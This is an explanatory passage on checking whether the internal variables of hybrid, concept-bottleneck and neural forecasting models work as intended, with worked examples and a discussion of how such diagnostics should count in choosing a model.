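Logging the daily parameters of a hybrid model, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a physical model, can reveal whether the network is compensating for a wrong structure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues simulated a river's flow from a single store with known parameters, then trained several hybrids on it. When the hybrid had the correct structure, the network kept the parameters nearly constant and recovered their true values. When the structure was wrong, the network compensated by raising the parameter k at low flow and lowering it at high flow. All the hybrids had a nearly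 perfect Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), a standard measure of how well predicted flow matches observed flow.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also measured the entropy of the network's hidden states, which is higher when the states vary more widely. A helpful structure should lower the entropy by leaving the network less to do. On the real catchments, the plain LSTM had lower entropy than every hybrid in 91 percent of cases, so the stores usually made the network's task harder. Among the hybrids, NonSense had the lowest median entropy, apparently because the network could easily reshape its structure. Low entropy therefore doesn't confirm that the stores work as their names suggest. They recommend inspecting the parameters and stores as well.

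### Equifinality

Even a bucket model with fixed parameters can have the wrong amount of water in its stores. Suppose rain flows through a "soil" store and then a "groundwater" store, each with an outflow of S / k, where S is the water it holds, and ignore evaporation. In one version, k is 2 days for soil and 20 for groundwater, and the other version swaps these values. If both stores start empty, the two versions produce identical river flow for any pattern of rain. But after a long period with 1 mm of rain a day, the soil holds 2 mm in the first version and 20 mm in the second.

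Hydrologists use the term equifinality, which they associate with Keith Beven, for cases where many parameter sets or model structures fit the records about equally well. It is closely related to the non-identifiability described earlier, but also covers fits that are only nearly equal. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the reasons it is hard to identify a catchment's dominant processes from model comparisons. Measurements of something other than river flow can help. In the two-store example, a single reliable measurement of the water in the soil would show which version is right.

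### Snow in networks that nobody told about snow

Some networks develop variables that track physical stores, such as snow, without being trained to. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained one LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two American catchments to predict river flow from the weather. In the LSTM for the snowy catchment, one cell correlated strongly with the amount of water held as snow. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, but only when temperatures were around or below freezing.

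The correlation alone is weak evidence, because Kratzert and colleagues picked the best of ten cells and the snow figures came from another hydrological model. A cell that only followed the seasons would also correlate with snow. The cell's response to its inputs is more convincing, since a seasonal cell would be unlikely to respond to precipitation only in the cold. However, they showed this response in detail for only one example.

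Using data from 669 British catchments, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, fitted linear probes to the 64 memory cells of a network that had learned only to predict river flow. The probes' estimates had a median correlation with ERA5-Land data of between 0.77 and 0.90 for soil moisture at four depths, and 0.84 for snow in the 33 catchments where snow matters.

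For soil 7 to 28 cm deep, pairing each catchment's cells with soil moisture from a different catchment lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.76. Shifting the data by half a year lowered it to 0.26. Much of the original correlation therefore reflects weather that British catchments share, although the cells also contain local information. A probe fitted to the recent weather itself would show how much the network adds to its inputs, but neither control includes one.

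The reference data also limit the test. With satellite-based soil moisture as the target, the correlation was only 0.64, but the satellite data and ERA5-Land correlated at just 0.50 with each other near the surface. When two references disagree this much, a mediocre match with one of them is weak evidence about the network.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared their results with these probes. The unnamed memory cells matched soil moisture better than the hybrid's named store (0.90 against 0.86). The comparison favours the probes because they learned from soil-moisture data and the hybrid's store did not. Still, the network carried the information without a named variable for it. The probes don't show that the network uses this information to predict river flow.

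### Networks that conserve water

Another approach builds the physical rule into the network. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, Wang and Gupta (2026) used units that each contain a store of water. Learned gates set how much of the water flows to the river, evaporates or stays, so the amounts always balance. Wang and Gupta trained separate models for 513 catchments in the United States and compared them with small LSTMs.

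In Wang and Gupta's study, the best water-conserving networks matched the median skill of the best LSTMs, 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with fewer weights on average (69 against 116). The test days came from the same years as the training days, which makes the test easier than forecasting a later period. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* had found that forcing the water to balance seems to reduce overall skill, because records of rain and river flow contain errors.

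Their results also show that the number of stores in the most accurate model is poor evidence of how many separate bodies of water a catchment has. Choosing the best design for each catchment gave a median skill of 0.83 with one store or LSTM state, 0.89 with up to two and 0.90 with up to five. When designs with up to five were available, the selected models had 4.4 on average, although designs with up to two were nearly as accurate.

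The names of the stores were also unreliable, since conserving water guarantees only that a store contains an amount of water, not that the water is snow. Some networks combined a "soil" unit with a "snow" unit that had first been trained on snow data, and both units were then trained on river flow alone. Wang and Gupta warn that the units may not keep their original roles after this. Networks with both units were preferred in 116 of the 153 catchments with little or no snow, possibly because rain bypasses the store in the snow unit, which gives the network a fast route to the river.

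### Concept bottlenecks

Designers also name variables after human concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced networks that first predict a list of named concepts, then compute the answer from those predictions alone. For example, a model might use an X-ray to predict whether a patient has bone spurs, then use this and other concepts to predict how severe the arthritis is. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A doctor can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

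Unlike the stores in a hybrid, the concepts have labels in the training data, so a developer can check how accurately the model predicts them. But an accurate score can still carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives bone spurs a score of 0.81 in mild cases and 0.89 in severe ones. Both scores correctly indicate bone spurs, but the next stage can also use the difference to predict severity.

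Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage with about 36,000 X-rays and ten concepts. They compared three ways to train the two stages. Joint training adjusts both together, sequential training finishes the concept stage first and trains the second stage on its predictions, and independent training trains the second stage on the true concepts. They also trained models that each used only one concept. The table shows the root mean squared error in the predicted severity grade.

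| Model | One concept (lowest to highest error) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts, no X-ray | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the model's score for one concept predicted severity almost as well as its scores for all ten, and far better than the true value of that concept did. The score must therefore have carried other information about severity. The three methods were almost equally accurate with all ten concepts, so the usual comparison of errors would not have revealed the problem.

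### Leakage without an incentive

Joint training encourages leakage because extra information in the concepts lowers the final error. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can also occur without joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using data that contained no fours or fives. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from its two scores whether each digit was odd or even.

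The true concepts were always "no", so they carried no information about the answer, and guessing would be right half the time. The second network was right 69 percent of the time, which requires at least 0.11 bits of information. The scores reflect how much an image looks like a four or a five, and this differs between, say, a nine and a zero.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The model had concepts for only two of the numbers. The experimenters measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. A model given only the true values of these two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The two concepts disagree in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the pairs of one "yes" and one "no" case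 are ties, and guessing gets half of those wrong. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

Several remedies failed. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare variable for the missing concept, but it did not consistently learn that concept. Removing correlations between the concepts still left information about each in the others. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round every score to 0 or 1. This prevents small differences in the scores from carrying extra information, but with enough concepts, the rounded scores together can still reveal a lot about the input.

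### Measuring leakage

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. It proposes ranking the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then predicting the answer from the least relevant concept, the two least relevant and so on, first with the learned concepts and then with the true ones. The score is based on how much better the learned concepts predict the answer on average. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) directly estimate the extra information about the answer that learned concepts carry beyond the true ones. However, they validated their measure mainly on synthetic data, and the result depends on the classifier used.

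*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two other measures to four designs:

- Concept-task leakage is the information a predicted concept carries about the answer, minus the information its true value carries.
- Interconcept leakage is the information two predicted concepts carry about each other, minus the information their true values carry.

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
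|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design has by far the best leakage score, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts. Extra information in the concepts can't improve the answer if the answer doesn't depend on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypassing the concepts as a form of leakage too. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if another test shows that the model uses its concepts. The figures also come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

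### Correcting a variable by hand

If a model uses a concept as intended, replacing a wrong value with the true one should usually improve the answer. Comparing the last two rows of Margeloiu and colleagues' table tests this, because both use the same second stage. With all ten concepts, replacing the independent model's concept predictions with the true values cut the error from 0.44 to 0.16. This is good evidence that the second stage responds correctly to the concepts taken together.

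In the models with one concept, however, replacing the predicted score with the true value increased the error for six of the ten concepts, by up to 0.05. The predicted scores probably carried extra information about severity that the correction removed. The evidence on joint training is unclear because the paper's text describes jointly trained models as harder to correct than independent ones, while the figure caption describes them as easier.

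The egg forecaster could have the same problem. Suppose a store sells 40 cartons in a shortage just before a quiet week, when customers will want only 82 instead of the usual 100. The designer's formula has no term for quiet weeks, but it gives the right forecast if r is 0.7:

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82

A value of 0.7 still counts as a shortage, so r passes the content test, but r also carries information about the calendar. Correcting r to 1 raises the forecast to 100 cartons and the error from 0 to 18. If the later layers ignored r, the correction would not affect the forecast. The designer should therefore correct r in many weeks and record how often the forecast improves, worsens or stays the same.

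The shelf records provide the independent measurements of shortages for this test. To judge how well r matches them, the designer also needs a wrong structure for comparison, as in the river study. The designer can train a version in which the formula receives r from a different branch, picked at random each week. Swapping the formula's two terms instead would not work, because the network could reverse the meaning of r, as described earlier. If the random-branch version forecasts just as accurately after shortages, other parts of the network are doing what r was meant to do. If its r matches the shelf records just as well, the match is no evidence that the original structure gave r its meaning.

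## Whether internal diagnostics should count when choosing a model

The forecaster with the lowest error may not be the one whose internal variables work as intended. Many internal differences are harmless, as when two networks store the same regime with opposite signs. An internal diagnostic should therefore influence the choice of model only if it provides useful information that forecast error does not. It might predict how the model will behave on new kinds of data, or show whether the model suits another purpose, such as comparing plans.

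### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it closes. The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "(()". A string such as "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, so a model's answer to it shows which rule the model has learned.

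All 270 models were at least 99 percent accurate on held-out strings like the training data. But when tested on 1,000 strings like "())(", 66 models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged these strings by their first symbol alone, although they did not do so on ordinary strings.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict this behavior from the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each position in the input contributes to a later calculation. They looked for heads that, on ordinary strings, separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that rejected most of these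 strings, 68 percent had such a head.

The table compares this predictor with two others on models that were not used to fit the predictors. Each score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
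| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Familiar settings predicted the rule better than the attention patterns did, and the attention patterns were more useful only for new settings. Finding a predictor like the attention patterns also requires earlier models whose behavior on unfamiliar data is known. If the developer also has unfamiliar data for the new model, testing the model on that data is simpler and more reliable than using such a predictor.

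Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removed the patterns. Models with one type of head then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. A diagnostic can therefore predict behavior without measuring its cause.

This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified them by their behavior on ordinary strings, as a developer would have to, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule.

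Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on in-distribution data could therefore make a component look unused even though it matters when conditions change.

### Predicting mistakes from causal variables

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's internal variables to predict which of its answers will be right. One task was to determine whether an item's price fell between two amounts. Interchange interventions had already located internal variables that record whether the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one.

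Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether these variables still work on a new question. It copies a variable's value from the new question into several questions that the model answered correctly, then counts how often the output changes as the intended calculation predicts. A low count suggests that the model has not computed the variable properly, so its answer to the new question is suspect. The egg store could copy r from a June shortage into earlier weeks and check whether the forecasts change to usual demand.

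The next table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the question. The scores are again ranking probabilities, where guessing would score 0.5, and come from the best version of each method.

| Task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
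| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Factual recall | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe was the best predictor on ordinary price questions, but its score fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency changed. The score for counterfactual simulation fell much less. This method did best in eight of ten shifted settings and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

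The advantage was smaller on the multiple-choice exam, which mixes subjects such as law and algebra. Huang and colleagues had only a rough account of how the model answers such varied questions. The method also requires running the model many times for each prediction. It ranks a single model's answers, which is a different task from ranking models. A developer could average the scores over unlabelled data from a new setting and choose the model with the higher average, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

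### Selecting models with simpler latent variables

Neuroscientists often use models to infer the latent state of a brain circuit, which they can't observe directly. They usually judge a model by co-smoothing, in which the model infers the latent state from some neurons and uses it to predict the activity of others. *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) tests whether good co-smoothing predictions mean that the inferred latent state is right.

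In an earlier version of the paper, Dabholkar and Barak simulated a system that cycled through four states and trained 400 models on its output. All the models had high co-smoothing scores, and the true states were easy to recover from the models' states. The models' states could not always be recovered from the true ones, because some models had states that corresponded to nothing in the real system. One model had learned the correct cycle along with extra states that led into and out of it. The extra states predicted the same neural activity as the real ones, so they didn't lower the score.

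Their remedy is a second score, few-shot co-smoothing:

1. Train the model as usual, then freeze the part that infers the latent state.
2. Fit a new decoder that predicts the held-out neurons from the latent state, using only k recordings.
3. Score the decoder on test recordings, and average the results over many different samples of k recordings.

Redundant states make the second step harder. Suppose the egg forecaster sets r to 1 for shortages in odd-numbered weeks and to 2 in even-numbered weeks. Its later layers forecast 100 in both cases, so the extra value doesn't increase its error. But a new decoder trained on only eight shortages would have about four examples of each value instead of eight of one, which doubles the variance of its estimates.

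In Dabholkar and Barak's simplest case, the expected log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by 1/(2k) without a redundant state and by 1/k with one. The difference is 0.1 nats for k = 5 but only 0.001 for k = 500. Redundant states are therefore easiest to detect with a small k, but if k is too small, some neurons may never fire in the sample.

Few-shot scores can differ widely between models with nearly equal ordinary co-smoothing scores. Two models of recordings from a monkey's brain had ordinary co-smoothing scores of 0.341 and 0.342, but their few-shot scores with 64 recordings were 0.292 and 0.012.

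The true states of a real brain are unknown, so Dabholkar and Barak checked the few-shot score against a second method, cross-decoding. For every pair of accurate models, they fitted a regression that predicts one model's latent state from the other's. If all accurate models contain the true state but have different extra states, the model whose state is easiest to predict from the others should have the fewest extra states. On four sets of brain recordings, models with better few-shot scores were also easier to predict from the others. Ordinary co-smoothing scores predicted poorly which models these would be.

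Cross-decoding requires training many models and comparing every pair. It can also fail if most of them share the same extra state, because that state will then look genuine. The few-shot score takes less computation, but it can fairly compare only models with the same type of decoder.

Both methods favor simple latent variables, and neither tests whether the original forecasts depend on those variables in the intended way. A redundant state may also be harmless to someone who only needs forecasts. The few-shot score is more directly useful to a store that plans to reuse r to forecast sales of a new product with little history.

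### Whether prediction is all that matters

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. This suggests that a developer of forecasting models should choose the one with the lowest error and ignore how it works. Friedman's view is close to instrumentalism, which holds that the aim of science is to predict observations. Realists, by contrast, want theories to describe what exists.

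An instrumentalist can still use internal diagnostics. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist because they treat attention patterns as evidence about future behavior, whether or not the patterns cause it. Held-out error also measures accuracy on only some of the predictions people want from a model. When a manager compares two prices, the model has to predict sales at both, but the store will charge only one.

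Another argument is that a model that leaves out a real cause can forecast better than one that includes it. Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) examines this difference between predicting and explaining. Suppose an outcome equals 0.1 times an input plus noise, and the input and noise each have a variance of 1. Leaving out the input adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating its effect, which with 50 observations adds about 1/50 = 0.02, so the simpler model forecasts better even though it is wrong about the cause. With 200 observations, estimating the effect adds only about 0.005, and the model that includes the cause forecasts better.

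A developer who needs forecasts from 50 observations should choose the simpler model. A planner who wants to know what happens when the input changes can't use that model, because it predicts no effect. How much, if at all, a diagnostic should count therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

### Whether accuracy carries over to new data

If the most accurate model on familiar data is also the most accurate on new data, a developer may not need to examine its internals. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between the two kinds of accuracy across many models and datasets, including photographs of objects and wildlife, and satellite images. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

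Later work found cases where models that perform better in distribution (ID) perform worse out of distribution (OOD). *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this pattern on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, across models that differed in random seed and length of training. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce such an inverse correlation.

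*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to tell these situations apart without labelled data from the new setting. It compares how often pairs of models agree with each other on familiar data and on new data. When accuracy on familiar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on new data, agreement was also strongly correlated across the two, with almost the same slope. Agreement was weakly correlated when accuracy was. Comparing models' outputs can therefore help a developer judge whether accuracy on familiar data is a reliable guide to accuracy on new data, without examining the models' internals.

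These studies cover classifiers, so the pattern may differ for forecasters. Even a strong correlation helps little in choosing between models with nearly the same accuracy. The transformers that judged parentheses were all at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, yet the share of unfamiliar strings they rejected ranged from none to nearly all. Internal diagnostics are most useful for close choices like these.

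### Noise, cost and optimization

An unreliable diagnostic can lead a developer to choose a worse model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict from a model's internals whether it will still solve a mathematics problem after the numbers or wording change. The paper reports results for two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of the activations was right 58.37 percent of the time (± 7.5 points) and a method based on the model's uncertainty 69.23 percent (± 10.13 points), compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer should give little weight to a probe this close to chance, even if the competition eventually produces better methods.

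Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose 20 forecasters all have a true mechanism consistency of 0.5, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.59 on average, although no forecaster is better than chance. Measuring the winner again on fresh data removes this bias.

Training a model to score well on a diagnostic is a more serious problem because a high score may then reflect only what the training rewarded, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments with directional supervision showed. Developers can keep a diagnostic informative by holding back some mechanisms from training, just as they hold back data to measure error.

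Forecast error has these problems too, since it is noisy and developers optimize it heavily. But it directly measures what a forecasting user wants, whereas a diagnostic usually matters only because it predicts something else. A developer should therefore ask for evidence that the diagnostic does predict it before rejecting a more accurate model.

### Stress tests that need only the outputs

A developer can also test for weaknesses by changing the data and measuring the forecasts. Lin, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Error Through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting*, did this with simulated series, for which they could calculate the best possible forecast. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

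expected squared error = unavoidable variance + (forecast − best possible forecast)²

Suppose the best possible forecast of egg demand is 100, the model forecasts 98, and demand has an unavoidable variance of 25. The expected squared error is 25 + 4 = 29. If the variance rises to 100 and the model forecasts 99, the expected squared error is 100 + 1 = 101. The error has more than tripled, even though the forecast is closer to the best possible one. Redesigning the model could reduce this error by at most 1.

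When the hidden regime switched more frequently, 14 of the 24 forecasters tested had a higher error but moved closer to the best possible forecast. In another experiment, strengthening the links between several series raised the expected error, but only 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the increase came from worse forecasts. The rest was unavoidable.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether patterns from their first round of experiments would reappear in new simulations. Only one of the five predictions they fixed in advance clearly held up. Output tests can therefore be as fragile as internal ones, and both need replication on new data.

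If a developer knows which change to expect and can simulate it or find examples, a stress test is usually a better basis for choosing a model than internal tests. It measures the outcome that matters and applies the same standard to every design. Internal tests are more useful when the developer can't produce the new conditions or wants to repair the model. A stress test would show that the calendar version of the egg forecaster fails in June, but not that r is the cause. Lin and colleagues likewise say that establishing whether a model can be repaired requires an intervention.

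### A choice between two forecasters

Suppose a store must choose between forecasters A and B. The developer has trained each from five random seeds and measured the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mechanism consistency for price, the share of cases in which a higher price lowers the forecast. Mechanism consistency depends only on outputs, but as with an internal diagnostic, the most accurate model may score badly on it, so the store must still decide whether it should count.

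| Seed | A: MAE | A: consistency | B: MAE | B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.52 | 0.101 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.62 | 0.099 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.31 | 0.102 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.40 | 0.103 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.100 | 0.41 | 0.102 | 0.97 |

The difference in average MAE is 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.001 to 0.005, so five seeds aren't enough to tell which forecaster is more accurate. The difference in consistency is much clearer, since the worst copy of B scores 0.95 and the best copy of A scores 0.62.

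If the MAE is in units of 50 cartons, A misses by 5.0 cartons a week on average and B by 5.1. A manager who uses the model only to order stock, and will keep setting prices as before, has a slight reason to prefer A and no reason to care about its consistency. If the store is about to change how it sets prices, B is the safer choice, because A may have learned that high prices accompany high demand, and that pattern could disappear under the new policy.

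Suppose the manager wants to use the model to set the price. Each carton costs the store $2. At $3.00 the store would sell 200 cartons and earn $200, and at $3.50 it would sell 120 and earn $180. If a model predicts higher sales at the higher price, its predicted profit at $3.50 will be more than $300, and a manager who uses that prediction to choose $3.50 will lose the store $20 a week. If the consistency scores apply to this decision, this error will occur in about 59 percent of weeks with A and about 3 percent with B. The expected losses are $11.80 and $0.60 a week, which matter far more than a tenth of a carton of forecast error.

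B can predict correctly that sales will fall but still get the size of the fall wrong. If it predicts only half of the true fall, it will forecast sales of 160 cartons and a profit of $240 at $3.50, and recommend the wrong price. The manager should reject A for this purpose, but should also check the size of the fall that B predicts, for example by changing the price in a few randomly chosen weeks.

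### Pass marks, tie-breakers and weighted scores

A developer can combine a diagnostic with forecast error in several ways. The table applies three of them to A and B.

| Rule | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Reject models with a consistency below 0.9, then choose the lowest MAE | B |
| Tie-breaker | Among models within 3 percent of the lowest MAE, choose the highest consistency | B |
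| Weighted score | Choose the lowest value of MAE + w × (1 − consistency) | B if w is above about 0.0036, otherwise A |

A pass mark suits a user who can't do without the property, such as the manager who sets prices. It prevents a small gain in accuracy from making up for a serious failure. But it can pass a model that scores 0.91 and fail one that scores 0.89, even when the gap is within measurement error. The developer can reduce this problem by requiring most seeds to pass or the whole confidence interval to lie above the mark.

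A tie-breaker suits a user who mainly wants forecasts but worries about changing conditions. Even if the diagnostic is noisy, the loss of accuracy can't exceed the chosen margin. The result depends on that margin, though, and with a margin of 1 percent the user would choose A. Dabholkar and Barak use the few-shot score in this way, comparing only models with high co-smoothing scores. On the brain recordings, they included every model that scored more than 80 percent of the best score, which is a generous margin if accuracy is the main goal.

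The weighted score uses all the information, but its weight is hard to justify. Suppose w is 0.01 and a third forecaster has an MAE of 0.090 and a consistency of 0.41. Its score of 0.0959 beats B's 0.1023, even though it gets the effect of price wrong more often than not. The right weight also changes with the units of the MAE. A weighted score makes most sense when the developer can express both kinds of failure in money, as in the pricing example.

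Whichever rule developers use, they should set it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they can choose a margin of 1 or 3 percent to favor a preferred model.

### What forecasters report now

Most forecasting research still compares models by their outputs. *SLiDE* (2026), which introduces a forecaster that uses known future inputs, is a typical recent example. Its key results are errors on standard datasets, errors on inputs outside the training range, and forecasting time. The tests on out-of-range inputs are a useful addition to average error, but they also measure outputs.

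No major forecasting leaderboard appears to rank models by an internal diagnostic. Zhang and colleagues note that forecasting benchmarks rarely include planned actions, so even tests of how a model responds to such actions are uncommon. Neuroscience is closer to using an internal diagnostic in this way. Dabholkar and Barak added the few-shot procedure to the software for a public benchmark that already scores co-smoothing.

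Developers do use information about a model's parts when they design new models. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCast*, automated this process with language-model agents. Their system first chooses the existing forecaster with the lowest error on a task. It then removes one component at a time and measures the change:

effect of removal = error without the component − original error

If the error rises clearly, the agents try to preserve what the component does, and if it falls, they look for a replacement. They then write and test a modified forecaster, for up to 20 rounds. A new version replaces the old one only if it has a lower forecast error across several seeds. A fixed program makes that decision so that the agents can't change the rules. The diagnostic therefore affects the choice of model only by influencing which ones the system tries.

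The final models had an MSE 2 to 12 percent lower than that of the original forecasters on three tasks. When Xu and colleagues repeated the process without the removal tests on one of these tasks, predicting pedestrian numbers in Melbourne, the final MSE was 0.1735 instead of 0.1626. This suggests that the tests helped, but leaving out either the dataset description or the use of evidence in planning had almost the same effect. Each comparison also seems to rest on a single run of the whole process, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

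The removal tests appear to retrain the forecaster each time, so they don't show whether the original forecaster used the component as intended.

### A reporting checklist

A developer who wants others to be able to judge a choice of model could report:

- **Purpose:** whether people will use the model only for forecasts, or also to compare plans or read its internal variables.
- **Intended role:** the specification for each important variable, with the date when the developer wrote it.
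- **Forecast error:** the result for every seed, on familiar data and under each change in conditions that users expect.
- **Diagnostics:** the result for every seed, with its controls and the share of cases left out.
- **Relevance:** any evidence that the diagnostic predicts errors or bad decisions in similar models.
- **Optimization:** whether training or model selection used the diagnostic, and the score on cases held back from both.
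- **Selection rule:** the pass mark, margin or weights, and whether a slightly different value would change the choice.
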